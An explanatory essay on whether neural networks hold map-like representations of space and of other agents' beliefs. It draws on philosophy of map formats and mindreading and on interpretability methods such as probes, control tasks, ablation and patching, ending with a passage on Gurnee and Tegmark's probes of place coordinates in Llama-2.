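# Probing neural networks for map-like representations of space and of other agents

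## Maps, sentences and the question of format

Neural networks are trained computer systems that represent their inputs as patterns of numbers. They include language models and many programs that play games or navigate mazes. Researchers have searched these patterns for the layout of places and for information about where other agents are, what they can do and what they believe. Some of this research also concerns format, which is how a representation organizes its information.

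Someone could describe a room, for example, in sentences: the door is in the middle of the south wall, the desk stands against the north wall directly opposite the door, and the lamp is two metres east of the desk. Or they could draw a floor plan with three marks on it. The list and the plan have the same content, which is what a representation is about, but their formats differ, and this affects how easily people can use and update them. The plan shows at a glance that the lamp is north-east of the door, while a reader of the list has to work this out by combining the sentences. If someone moves the lamp to the west wall, they can correct the plan by moving one mark, but to correct the list they have to find every sentence that mentions the lamp.

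A network that holds the layout of a room may work more like the list or more like the plan, and finding the layout in its numbers does not show which. A researcher could make four separate claims about the lamp's position: that it can be recovered from the network, that the network holds more information about it than can be read from the simplest inputs, that the network uses this information to produce its output, and that the information is in a map-like format. The first three can all be true of a network that works like the list.

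### Layers, tokens and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes new numbers to the next layer. An activation is the vector (ordered list) of numbers that one layer computes for one input position or time step. Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" freely. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) describes them applying it to single neurons, whole layers and the entire space of activations.

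A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at each layer. In the sentence "The lamp is east of the desk", the activation for "desk" can draw on the activations for earlier words, so it may also contain information about the lamp. A network that steers an agent through a maze works in time steps and often has a recurrent memory, a vector that it carries between steps and updates with each observation. When the current observation doesn't reveal the agent's position, any information the network has about that position must be in this memory.

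Calling part of a network map-like is a claim about how these vectors behave. The vectors don't have to be laid out like a floor plan. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, argues that format depends on how users access and manipulate a representation, which other representations the same system generates, and how changing one part alters what the whole represents. Physically different marks can be used in the same way. In the brain, for example, place cells (neurons that fire when an animal enters one particular region of its surroundings) are not arranged in the order of the places they respond to. Guest and Martin mention this in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?* while critiquing inner maps.

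### Sentences, maps and graphs

A sentential format has separate parts and rules for combining them, as a sentence has words and grammar. In "Boris is wise", the predicate "is wise" combines with a name to form a sentence that is true or false. The arrangement of the words does not resemble Boris's being wise, and the same grammar works equally well for describing age, weight, ownership or place.

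Maps combine their parts differently from sentences. In *Mapping the Minds of Others* (2019), the philosopher Boyle uses the term "basic map" for the simplest kind, which has only a stock of simple icons that stand for objects or properties and a rule for combining them. Under this rule, called spatial isomorphism, placing two icons in some spatial relation represents that the things they stand for are in the matching relation. The rule comes from Camp's *Thinking with maps* (2007), an essay on whether thought could occur in maps, written when philosophers mostly modelled thought on language.

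On this account, as Boyle describes it, a map contains information that would take an unwieldy set of sentences to reproduce. It also makes implications explicit. A map that puts Seattle north of Portland and west of Spokane also shows that Portland is south-west of Spokane, which a reader of the corresponding sentence would have to infer. A map is also easy to correct, because moving one icon revises its relations to all the others and keeps the whole map consistent. However its icons are combined, though, a map can represent only where things are.

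A graph-like format stores items as nodes and each stated relation as a separate link, with no shared coordinates. "Desk, north of, door" is one link and "lamp, east of, desk" is another. A system can infer the relation between lamp and door by following both links, but that relation isn't stored until it does. A researcher who asks only about relations stated in the input can easily mistake a graph for a map, so telling them apart takes an experiment designed for that purpose.

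Some philosophers deny that maps and sentences differ fundamentally. Pratt, and separately Casati and Varzi, analyse maps as predications that assign properties to locations. Camp replies that propositional structure is digital, universal, asymmetrical and recursive, and finds little evidence of these features in maps. "Boris is wise" is asymmetrical because the name fills a gap in the predicate and the two cannot swap roles. Recursion lets the whole sentence become part of a longer one. The parts of a map have no such hierarchy and form a single holistic arrangement. Camp limits the argument to physical maps and sets aside its bearing on minds, so applying it to a neural network extends it. The dispute matters little for what follows because, as Boyle points out, the expressive limits of maps hold on either analysis.

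Camp concedes that the information in any map could also be written as an extremely long sentence giving the colour of every dot. Two systems can therefore have the same content in different formats, so a researcher who has recovered all the spatial content of a network's activation still does not know its format.

A more exact notion comes from Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. Philosophers, they explain, call a format iconic when it preserves relations in the world as relations in the internal state, and machine-learning researchers call the same property equivariance. Let f be the function that takes a scene s to an activation, and let g be a change to the scene, such as sliding the lamp one metre east. Then f is equivariant if some matching change ρ(g) to the activation satisfies

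f(g(s)) = ρ(g)(f(s))

for every scene s. One can move the lamp and then run the network, or run the network and then apply the matching change to its activation, and the result is the same. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing, as when an activation that signals a cat stays the same whatever the angle of view.

Equivariance for each object separately is not enough for a map, because the activations preserve relations between objects only if the objects share coordinates. Suppose a network stores an object at position (x, y) as the vector xu + yv, where u and v are fixed directions in activation space that are the same for every object. Moving any object one metre east adds u. If a lamp is two metres east of a desk, subtracting the desk's vector from the lamp's gives 2u, even though the network never stored that relation explicitly. If the lamp and the desk instead had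 different pairs of directions, a researcher could still recover both positions without error, and each vector would still change predictably as its object moved, but subtracting one vector from the other would no longer give the lamp's position relative to the desk.

### Mapping another creature's mind

Boyle applies the notion of format to mindreading, the ability to ascribe mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. Boyle was responding to a 2016 finding by Krupenye and colleagues that great apes looked in anticipation towards the place where a person with an outdated, and therefore false, belief about an object's location would search for it. Boyle grants for the sake of argument that the apes took the person to have a state that can be accurate or inaccurate. This may not mean that apes understand minds much as people do.

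Boyle argues that the conclusion does not follow. Any state that represents the world, accurately or not, does so in some format. A creature that ascribes such states to others may therefore treat them as having a particular format, which limits the states it can ascribe. People evidently treat beliefs as sentence-like, at least much of the time. They allow for beliefs about beliefs, beliefs about "some" and "every", and beliefs that lead to action through their logical connections. Another creature might treat all beliefs as basic maps, and Boyle calls such a creature a mindmapper.

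Her example has two characters, Nila and Robin, on opposite sides of a river, with some food on Robin's side. Nila, a mindmapper, ascribes to Robin a map with icons for the two of them, the river and the food. If Robin sees Nila carry the food across, Nila moves one icon on that map, which updates every relation she takes Robin to believe in. If Robin is not looking, Nila leaves the icon where it was and so ascribes a false belief to Robin.

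The map becomes inadequate when Robin goes to the old spot and finds it empty. Nila must remove the food icon, since Robin no longer believes the food is there. But Robin may well believe that the food still exists somewhere, and a basic map cannot express this because it can represent that a thing exists only by giving it a location. A basic map cannot express identity either. Suppose Robin learns that Nila and a supposed second person, Cleo, are the same individual. If Nila deletes one icon, the map has the right number of people but loses what Robin learned. If Nila instead puts both icons on one spot, the map wrongly represents Robin as believing that two people are standing together.

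Properties other than location are also hard to map. A mindmapper could have one icon for red apples and another for green ones, but these would be unrelated simple signs, so they could not express that the same apple is red to Robin and green to Nila. Mapmakers get around such limits by adding notation, such as colouring the icons or linking two of them with an equals sign. Boyle answers that these hybrids can represent more, but only by losing some of the transparency and ease of correction that made the map attractive.

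Negation is less clear-cut. Many theorists hold that if a map's symbols include a lake icon and no lake is drawn in a region, the map represents that the region has no lake. Others, including Camp and Sober, think readers infer this from how people use maps. If the first view is right, a basic map can express absence from a region, but it would be hard to use one to distinguish Robin's belief that there is no food nearby from Robin's having no view.

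Boyle does not claim that apes are mindmappers. The ape experiments concern beliefs about location, which a mindmapper and a sentence-minded mindreader can ascribe equally well. To tell the two apart, she proposes a test with a ball that changes colour when pressed. An agent puts the ball in a box and leaves, and an experimenter switches its colour. When the agent returns, the box is either still there or gone, and she has to press a red or a yellow button to match the colour she believes the ball to be. A creature that ascribes sentence-like beliefs should expect her to press the wrong button in both conditions. A mindmapper should expect this only when the box is present, because without a location for the ball there is nowhere on the map to put its icon.

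Such tests can rule out mindmapping but cannot establish it, since a creature with a richer format can do anything a mindmapper can. Boyle also considers the objection that a language with a restricted vocabulary would show the same limits as a map. She answers that the restriction would be ad hoc, whereas the limits of maps follow from what maps are. That answer is weaker for an artificial network. If the training data contain only questions about location, that would explain a narrow vocabulary, and the network's failures with colour or identity would be weak evidence about its format.

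### Registrations as maps

In a related proposal that starts from human infants, Apperly and Butterfill suggested in 2009 that people have two systems for tracking what others believe, one flexible and slow and the other fast and limited. The fast system tracks "registrations". A registration relates an agent, an object and a location. It persists after the object passes out of sight, and it can be incorrect if someone has moved the object. Apperly and Butterfill also describe "signature limits" on the fast system. It cannot handle quantifiers, indefinitely complex combinations of properties, or the distinction between an object and how it appears to someone. They say it might handle large melons and yellow melons, but probably not large yellow melons.

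Velázquez Coccia (2018), in *(Mind)-Reading Maps*, finds that these limits do not separate registrations from simple beliefs, and proposes that the two differ in format because registrations are map-like. Maps encode spatial relations efficiently, and their limitations roughly match those of registrations. She also argues that many infant experiments that seem to concern other properties are actually about location. In one of them, 18-month-olds watch an agent who wants to hide a key in a toy penguin that comes apart, and who may be mistaken about which of two penguins that is. On her reading, the infants need only track where the agent takes the divisible penguin to be.

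The fit is real but loose, because an agent, an object and a location make a triple. A table of triples can be a graph-like store as easily as a map, especially if "location" is only a label such as "yellow box". Velázquez Coccia allows that the map may be topological, like a subway map, recording relations such as inside and behind without distances. This makes the proposal more plausible but makes the map harder to distinguish from a set of links. She also acknowledges that the idea of infants attributing maps to other agents is still speculative.

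Her proposal brings out two senses in which a network's representation of an agent could be map-like. The network's own format may be map-like, in that its activations hold the agent's position, or the place where the agent believes the lamp to be, in shared coordinates. The network may also represent the agent's beliefs as map-like, which is Boyle's hypothesis about apes applied to machines. The second doesn't require the first, since a program could use a file of English sentences to record where each icon sits on each agent's map. It would then ascribe map-like beliefs in a sentential format. Velázquez Coccia combines the two senses by placing the other agent's map inside the infant's. She notes that this requires maps that can contain maps, and leaves open whether such maps are possible.

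A researcher has to study activations to learn the network's own format, whereas mindmapping would show up as a narrow gap in performance. A mindmapping network with one icon for red balls and another for yellow ones could predict what people will do when they have an outdated belief about a ball's colour and think it is in a particular place. It would fail with people who have a belief about the ball's colour but no idea where the ball is.

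### What a map-like format predicts

The table lists four consequences of storing positions on a map. Camp and Boyle were writing about maps and minds, so every row extends their claims to neural networks.

| If the format is map-like | If the network stores separate sentences or links | Where the prediction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations that the input never stated come without extra inference | Stated relations are available first, and others need further steps | Camp, as Boyle reports her |
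| A position fixes the item's relations to all other positions, even those the input left open | The network can hold one relation and leave the rest undecided | An inference from spatial isomorphism; Boyle notes that a map cannot represent a thing without placing it |
| Moving one item changes many relations at once and keeps them consistent | Changing one entry leaves the others as they were | Camp, as Boyle reports her |
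| Negated, general and identity beliefs are hard to express | Sentences express all of these; links can express some | Boyle on identity, and on bare existence following Camp; Velázquez Coccia on negation |

A map's advantage over a list of separate relations grows with the number of items. Ten objects on a floor have 45 pairwise relations, but a map can specify them all with 20 numbers, two for each object. If one object moves, a system that stored the relations separately might have to correct as many as nine of them.

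No single prediction is decisive. "Without extra inference" needs a measurable meaning in a network, for instance that an unstated relation becomes available at the same layer as the stated ones, or that errors do not accumulate as the chain of intermediate objects lengthens. A map drawn on paper must fix every relation, but a network's representation might not. Someone drawing a plan who knows only that the lamp and the chair are both east of the desk must put one of them further east or both in line, while a network might represent a range of possible positions. It would then fail the prediction even though it had shared coordinates. A language model plainly can write "the lamp is not on the desk", so the limit on negation and identity could apply at most to some of its activations, with others representing what the map cannot.

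### Who reads the map

Guest and Martin object to the widespread practice of explaining behaviour by a cognitive map, an internal representation of a layout that lets an animal take new routes and make inferences beyond its experience. A paper map needs someone to draw it and someone to read it. If a rat finds its way because it has a map in its head, something in the head must read that map, and the reader needs the abilities the map was supposed to explain. The explanation then either requires an endless series of readers or depends on the scientist, who draws the map from the recordings and reads it. Guest and Martin consider the map "computationally inert" unless a theory supplies a reader.

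Guest and Martin argue that more correlations would not help. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, but hardly anyone would say that the brick represents the weather. Similarity of structure is only slightly better evidence, because the spatial task itself supplies the structure. Finding that structure in the recordings shows that such a map is possible, but not how it arises or whether the animal uses it. Guest and Martin would accept the term if theorists explained what does the computing and why its format is map-like rather than linguistic. They also cite two mechanisms that Epstein and colleagues require, one that ties the coordinates to things the animal can perceive and one that plans a route, and say that neither has been found yet.

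The objection is weaker for artificial networks, because a researcher can inspect every operation between an activation and the output. The rest of the network reads an activation by doing arithmetic on it. If one layer holds the positions of a lamp and a desk and a later layer subtracts them to produce "east", the regress stops, because subtraction doesn't require an understanding of rooms. An answer to Guest and Martin would show how the input sets the positions, which later computation uses them, and whether changing one position alone shifts the output by the predicted amount.

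Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish information in a usable format from information that a system actually uses. They observe that usability depends on the reader, much as an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone with the key. But they put more weight than Guest and Martin do on findings about usable format as support for an account of how a system could possibly work. Their view seems better for networks, if only because researchers who can read off a position know where to intervene.

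Showing that a network uses a representation would not settle its format. A network that answered from a list of stored relations would also change its answer about the lamp and the desk if someone altered the entry for that pair, but its answer about the lamp and the door would stay the same.

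## What probes and interventions can show

A probe is a small model trained to predict a variable, such as the position of a lamp, from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. It tests what information the activations contain. An intervention tests what the rest of the network does with that information, by changing the activations while the network runs and observing the output.

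### Training a probe

Suppose a language model reads a thousand descriptions of rooms, each with a lamp somewhere in it. A researcher picks a layer and a token, perhaps the full stop that ends each description, and records the activation h there and the lamp's true coordinates y. The researcher then sets some rooms aside for testing and fits the probe to the rest.

For coordinates the usual probe is ridge regression. It predicts y as Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant, and it chooses both to minimise

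Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − (Whᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

over the training rooms. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The penalty matters because an activation may have several thousand entries, more than there are rooms, and an unpenalised probe could then fit the training rooms perfectly even if the activations had nothing to do with lamps. For categories, such as "east of the desk" and "west of the desk", researchers use logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each category and converts the sums into probabilities.

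Only the score on the test rooms counts. For categories this is usually accuracy, the share of correct answers. For coordinates it is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. If four lamps stand 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres east of the door and the probe predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average every time would give 20, so R² is 0.9. A probe no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

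### When the probe does the work

A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), can find variables that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute them itself. Suppose an activation holds only a lamp's distance r from a door and its bearing θ from north. The lamp's coordinates relative to the door are r sin θ and r cos θ, and an MLP can learn that formula from examples even if the network being probed never calculates them. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

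Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, in which the researcher gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while an MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP could therefore have reached its score on the real task largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and the real-task score by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

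Comparing accuracy on the real and control tasks can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy on the real task than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had a wider gap between the real and control tasks (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage may come from easier access to each word's identity.

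Others have questioned what a control score measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, observe that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task almost perfectly, so the task is a poor imitation of a natural problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a high control score must come from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should learn the random labels from any activations, including those of a network with random weights.

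Control tasks work because the same words occur in training and test data. If a researcher assigns random coordinates to cities and then tests on new cities, every probe will fail, so the result doesn't show how much a probe could memorise. In spatial experiments, control tasks are more useful when the same few objects recur across many scenes.

Another check is to retrain the probe on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Random weights scramble the input but often preserve most of its information, so a probe can still score well. If it scores as well as it does on the trained network, the result is no evidence that training produced a representation of space. A higher score on the trained network shows that training made the variable easier to read, but this may be only because training made words easier to tell apart, which would help almost any probe.

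### Three places and a lookup table

Even a simple linear probe with a perfect score may reveal very little about geometry. Take three places, A at (0,0), B at (3,0) and C at (0,4), and a network that gives each a one-hot code, a vector with a single 1 in the entry reserved for that place:

| Place | Coordinates | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| B | (3,0) | (0,1,0) |
| C | (0,4) | (0,0,1) |

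Suppose a network represents places at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,4) with the codes (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). A probe that multiplies the second entry by 3 to get x and the third by 4 to get y recovers all three positions exactly. But each pair of codes is √2 apart, while the places are 3, 4 and 5 apart, so the network has only arbitrary labels for the places, and the spatial layout comes from the probe. A fourth place would need a fourth entry, which was zero in all the training data. The probe has no weight for that entry, so it would put the new place at (0,0) regardless of its true position.

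Comparing distances directly can expose such a code. Neuroscientists developed the method, representational similarity analysis, for brain recordings. The researcher measures the activity for each stimulus and computes the dissimilarity of every pair. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) describes the result as a square matrix with zeros along the diagonal. The researcher then correlates this matrix with one made from the real distances. *Representational geometry* (2013) explains that this avoids having to match individual units in one system with units in another. For the one-hot codes, every entry off the diagonal is √2, so the matrix doesn't show which places are close together.

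A correlation between distances can be misleading, though. Suppose the activations contain a map of A, B and C, but one metre east moves the activation three times as far as one metre north. The distances become 9, 4 and about 9.8, and their correlation with the true distances is only 0.13. A later layer could still subtract one position from another and get the right answer, because the places share coordinates. The correlation can also be misleadingly high. If each activation combined the true coordinates with a one-hot code ten times as large as the one above, the distances would be about 14.5, 14.7 and 15. They would correlate almost perfectly with the true distances, even though they differ from each other by less than 4% and nearly all of each distance comes from the labels.

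Baker and colleagues note that the distances between all pairs of activations are enough to predict how well a linear probe can divide the stimuli into any two groups. A linear probe can make every such division of one-hot codes, but not of a flat map. If four places form a square, for example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. So if a linear probe succeeds at every arbitrary grouping of places, the activations are not purely a two-dimensional map, though they may still contain one among other features.

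The choice of test places also matters. If the researcher holds out places at random, most will have neighbours in the training data. A probe could then do quite well even if the network stored only the region of each place, by learning each region's average position. Holding out a whole region removes this shortcut, because the probe never learns where that region lies. If the network uses one set of coordinates everywhere, a probe trained on the other regions should still work. Failure is harder to interpret, because the coordinates might bend or stretch in the held-out region, and even good probes are less reliable outside the range of their training data.

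### Floor, ceiling and headroom

An R² of 0.6 on new rooms could still be trivial. If lamps usually stand on desks and every description says where the desk is, anyone could guess the lamp's position fairly well without reading about the lamp. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best R² available from a stated set of simple inputs, such as the position of the desk. The ceiling is the best R² available from everything the network receives. For a target T and simple inputs O,

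floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

where Var(T | O) is how much T still varies once O is known, and E averages this over the possible values of O. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. A network that computes its activations from the input alone cannot contain more information about T than the input does, so no probe of it can beat the true ceiling, apart from chance variation in the test data. The floor is not a minimum, since a probe can easily score below it. It is the score a probe must exceed before it is evidence of anything beyond the simple inputs.

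The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and Garg's normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, an R² of 0.6 gives U = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, the same R² gives U = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. The first network adds little to what the simple inputs give, while the second adds most of what is possible.

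Garg tested the method on a problem where both reference points can be calculated exactly. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, received an effect estimate and its sampling variance from each of 32 simulated scientific studies and had to predict the true overall effect. To weight the studies properly, a network also has to infer how much the true effects differ from study to study, which is not in the input. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both the stated variances and this hidden spread. The stated variances were the simple inputs.

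Garg then shifted the data so that sampling noise, rather than the hidden spread, caused most of the variation. In the largest network the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, mainly because the noisier data contained less information about the hidden spread. The ceiling dropped from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, a change well within the variation between training runs, so the lower R² does not indicate that the representation deteriorated.

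Even so, the network's prediction error rose twelvefold. It went from 1.03 to 2.08 times the error of an ideal estimator that is given the hidden spread. Some of this relative increase may be unavoidable, because the network is not given the spread. But later layers can also make worse use of a representation that stays intact, and U would not detect that.

Spatial data can easily leave a probe with no headroom between the baseline accuracy and the best achievable accuracy. If every lamp stands on a desk, the desk's position already gives the lamp's, which raises the baseline to the best achievable accuracy. If the descriptions rarely say where the lamp is, the best achievable accuracy drops towards the baseline. In either case, a probe can reveal almost nothing about whether the network tracks the lamp, so the researcher needs to use different rooms.

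Outside simulations, researchers have to estimate both reference points. Garg does this by training several kinds of predictor, including ridge regression, an MLP and ensembles of decision trees, on the simple inputs and on the full input. Garg uses separate data to train the predictors, choose the best one and score it. Underestimating either reference point can make U look too high. For published probes of language models, including ones for geography and the board game Othello, Garg could not estimate the ceiling reliably in most cases and set it to 1. For example, predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data cannot supply.

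U also becomes unstable when the headroom is small. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. Garg trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without using a language model, and it scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Because this left so little headroom, U ranged from −0.24 to 0.27, and Garg compared the raw accuracies instead. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording was meant to reveal that attribute. The probes' accuracy therefore cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user.

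The baseline a probe must beat also depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. Garg found that wording alone predicted the truth of statements such as "one number is larger than another" almost perfectly. A wording classifier trained on those statements scored at chance (0.49) on Spanish–English translations, whereas published probes of Llama-2 trained and tested the same way reached an accuracy of 0.97. Testing a probe on a region left out of its training data uses the same idea, since a cue that works in one place may be useless in another.

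A researcher can usually lower the floor by choosing less informative simple inputs, so Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe scores, or reporting a series of floors from increasingly informative inputs. Reporting a series seems more important, because a single U depends on the inputs chosen for its floor.

### Ablation, steering and patching

A probe can beat a well-chosen baseline and still read information that the network ignores. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of an activation with two parts, one of which holds the state of the world, in a network whose later layers read only the other part. A probe would find the state, but erasing it would not change the network's output, so an intervention would show that the network doesn't use it.

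Ablation removes part of an activation. A researcher can set a unit to zero or to its average value, or delete a direction d of length 1 by replacing h with h − (h·d)d. If the model then gets the lamp's position wrong, it needed something in the removed part. But the same direction could carry information other than the position, and any large change may disrupt the network generally. It helps to ablate a random direction of similar importance for comparison and to check that unrelated answers stay the same. Baker and colleagues cite a parallel from the brain, where damage to the fusiform face area impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. If ablation has no effect, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

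Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation. If a probe associates the direction u with one metre east, the researcher can replace the activation h with h + 3u and ask the model where the lamp is. If the answer changes from "west of the desk" to "east of the desk", the added vector can change the output as predicted. But it may have made the word "east" more likely without moving the lamp on any internal map. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher can ask other questions that depend on the lamp's position, such as whether it is now nearer the window or the door. The vector's length also matters, because a very long one can push the activation far outside its normal range.

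Patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. For example, a researcher might run the model on two descriptions that differ only in where the lamp is, then copy one token's activation from the second run into the first. If the answer switches, the copied activation carries the information that changed it. Repeating this for each layer and token locates that information, and the copied activation is one the network produces on its own. However, patching copies every difference between the two runs that the activation encodes. In a late layer, this may include the finished answer, "east", so a successful patch there does not show that the activation held a position.

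A well-known intervention sets a unit to a fixed value. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron that closely tracked whether a review was positive or negative. As Li and colleagues recount, fixing the neuron at zero made the network generate negative text, and fixing it at one made it generate positive text. The neuron therefore affected the text's sentiment, though it did not by itself determine the next character.

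If changing a representation doesn't change a network's behavior, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, particularly in a transformer. Li and colleagues explain that several layers may read and write the same information, so a change at one layer may have little effect unless the researcher repeats it at others. Even when an intervention succeeds, the representation's format may remain unclear. Baker and colleagues give the example of the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain. Neuroscientists have known for decades that it responds to small moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still disagree about what exactly it represents and in what format.

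### Criteria for a world model

"World model" is a common name for the kind of internal representation that these methods look for, but researchers mean different things by it. Li and colleagues offer a definition that can be tested. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images of a living room and controls the motors. The real room is the world W, and the proposed model M is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The network contains this model if two routes from the room to M agree:

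φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here α turns the room w into a camera image, f₁ is the part of the network that turns the image into an activation, and g reads M from the activation, as a probe does. φ maps the room directly to the floor plan. Both φ and g must be simple. For example, g could be a linear function and φ something a person could easily understand. Otherwise, g could compute M itself, and any network would qualify. The match need only be approximate, since few networks do anything perfectly.

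Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function reads M directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function reads M from the output. A network trained to report the robot's position would have to contain that position, so finding it there would be no surprise.
- It is *causal* if M predicts some aspect of the output that varies, such as whether the robot turns left. It is causally complete if M determines the whole output.
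- It is *local* if all this holds only in some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of much of the world, including its geography. A long enough sequence of single measurements from a moving system can also be sufficient to reconstruct the system's full state. A network that receives such data may pass the structure along without having computed it. Garg's floor is based on a similar comparison, but it gives a degree instead of a yes or no and can be used with any stated set of simple inputs.

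These conditions do not require a map-like format. A network could recognise A, B and C from photographs, give them the one-hot codes above, and choose a route from a lookup table. A linear probe could then read the coordinates from its activations. If the photographs were varied enough, no linear function could read the coordinates from the pixels. The chosen routes would depend on the place without revealing its exact coordinates. The network could therefore have a learned, emergent and causal world model in the sense of Li and colleagues while still storing three unrelated labels.

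An intervention could show whether a network calculates with coordinates or looks up routes in a table. Li and colleagues recommend testing the causal condition on activations that no real input produces. For example, the probe reads (0, ½, ½), which is halfway between the codes for B and C, as the point (1.5, 2). A network that calculates with coordinates should produce a route suited to that point. A table has no entry for it, so a network that relies on one might produce the route for B, the route for C or something meaningless.

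### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

For the lamp in the described room, each claim needs its own evidence:

1. *The position is decodable.* A probe predicts it in rooms that were not in the training data. The network might only be passing along the words of the description.
2. *The probe score is above the floor.* The probe does better than the best prediction from simple inputs chosen in advance, such as the desk's position and the words near "lamp". The later layers might still ignore the information.
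3. *The network uses the position.* Changing it in the activation changes the answers that depend on it, in the predicted direction, and leaves other answers alone. The network might still be reading separate entries from a list.
4. *The position is in a map-like format.* The lamp shares coordinates with the desk, the door and the window, so moving it once alters its relation to all three, including relations that the description never stated.

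The claims are ordered by how much each implies about the network's internal organisation, but a later claim does not always entail the earlier ones. A network may use a position given directly in the input, which satisfies the third claim but not the second. It may also arrange positions in a regular map that no later layer uses. Showing that a network works from a map therefore requires evidence that the same activations satisfy both the third and fourth claims.

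## Coordinates of real places in language models

The text used to train a language model often mentions cities, rivers and countries, so the model could learn a map of the real world without being given one. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations that place names produce, and the predictions formed a recognisable map. Several later studies use the same data to test how much of that map comes from the model.

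### Probing the names of places

Gurnee and Tegmark took 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, including cities, lakes, islands and buildings. They left out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. Two further sets covered 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token, the first point at which a model that reads from left to right has received the whole name. A ridge probe then predicted the coordinates. These are its R² scores on test places, at a layer 60% of the way through each model:

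| Places | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes improved the world scores by at most 0.02, so linear probes recovered nearly as much information. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn more than superficial statistics and have "basic ingredients of a world model".

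Gurnee and Tegmark also considered that Llama-2 might only have a separate feature for each country, with the probe learning where each country is. To check, they left out one country from the probe's training data and tested the probe on that country. They measured proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. It rose from 0.121 to 0.188 when a US state was left out, and from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance, when a New York borough was left out.

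The probes tended to put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the centre of that data but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark regarded this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features, which the probe has to convert into human coordinates. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional features that cross national borders could produce the same result. Leaving out a whole type of place, such as natural landmarks, worsened the predictions less (0.113 to 0.147), so the model seems to encode the locations of cities and lakes in much the same way.

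To find out whether the model uses this code, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons track location for every type of place in the data. Setting one of them to zero in Llama-2-7B most harmed predictions of climate codes, mainly for tropical places. When they set another to zero, the most harmed predictions included the final word of phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe". The model evidently uses these neurons, but the results don't show that they encode coordinates, because neurons for categories such as "tropical" or "European" would give the same results. Gurnee and Tegmark also ran a more informative experiment, in which they fixed a neuron at a series of values, but only with a neuron for time. This changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a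 book.

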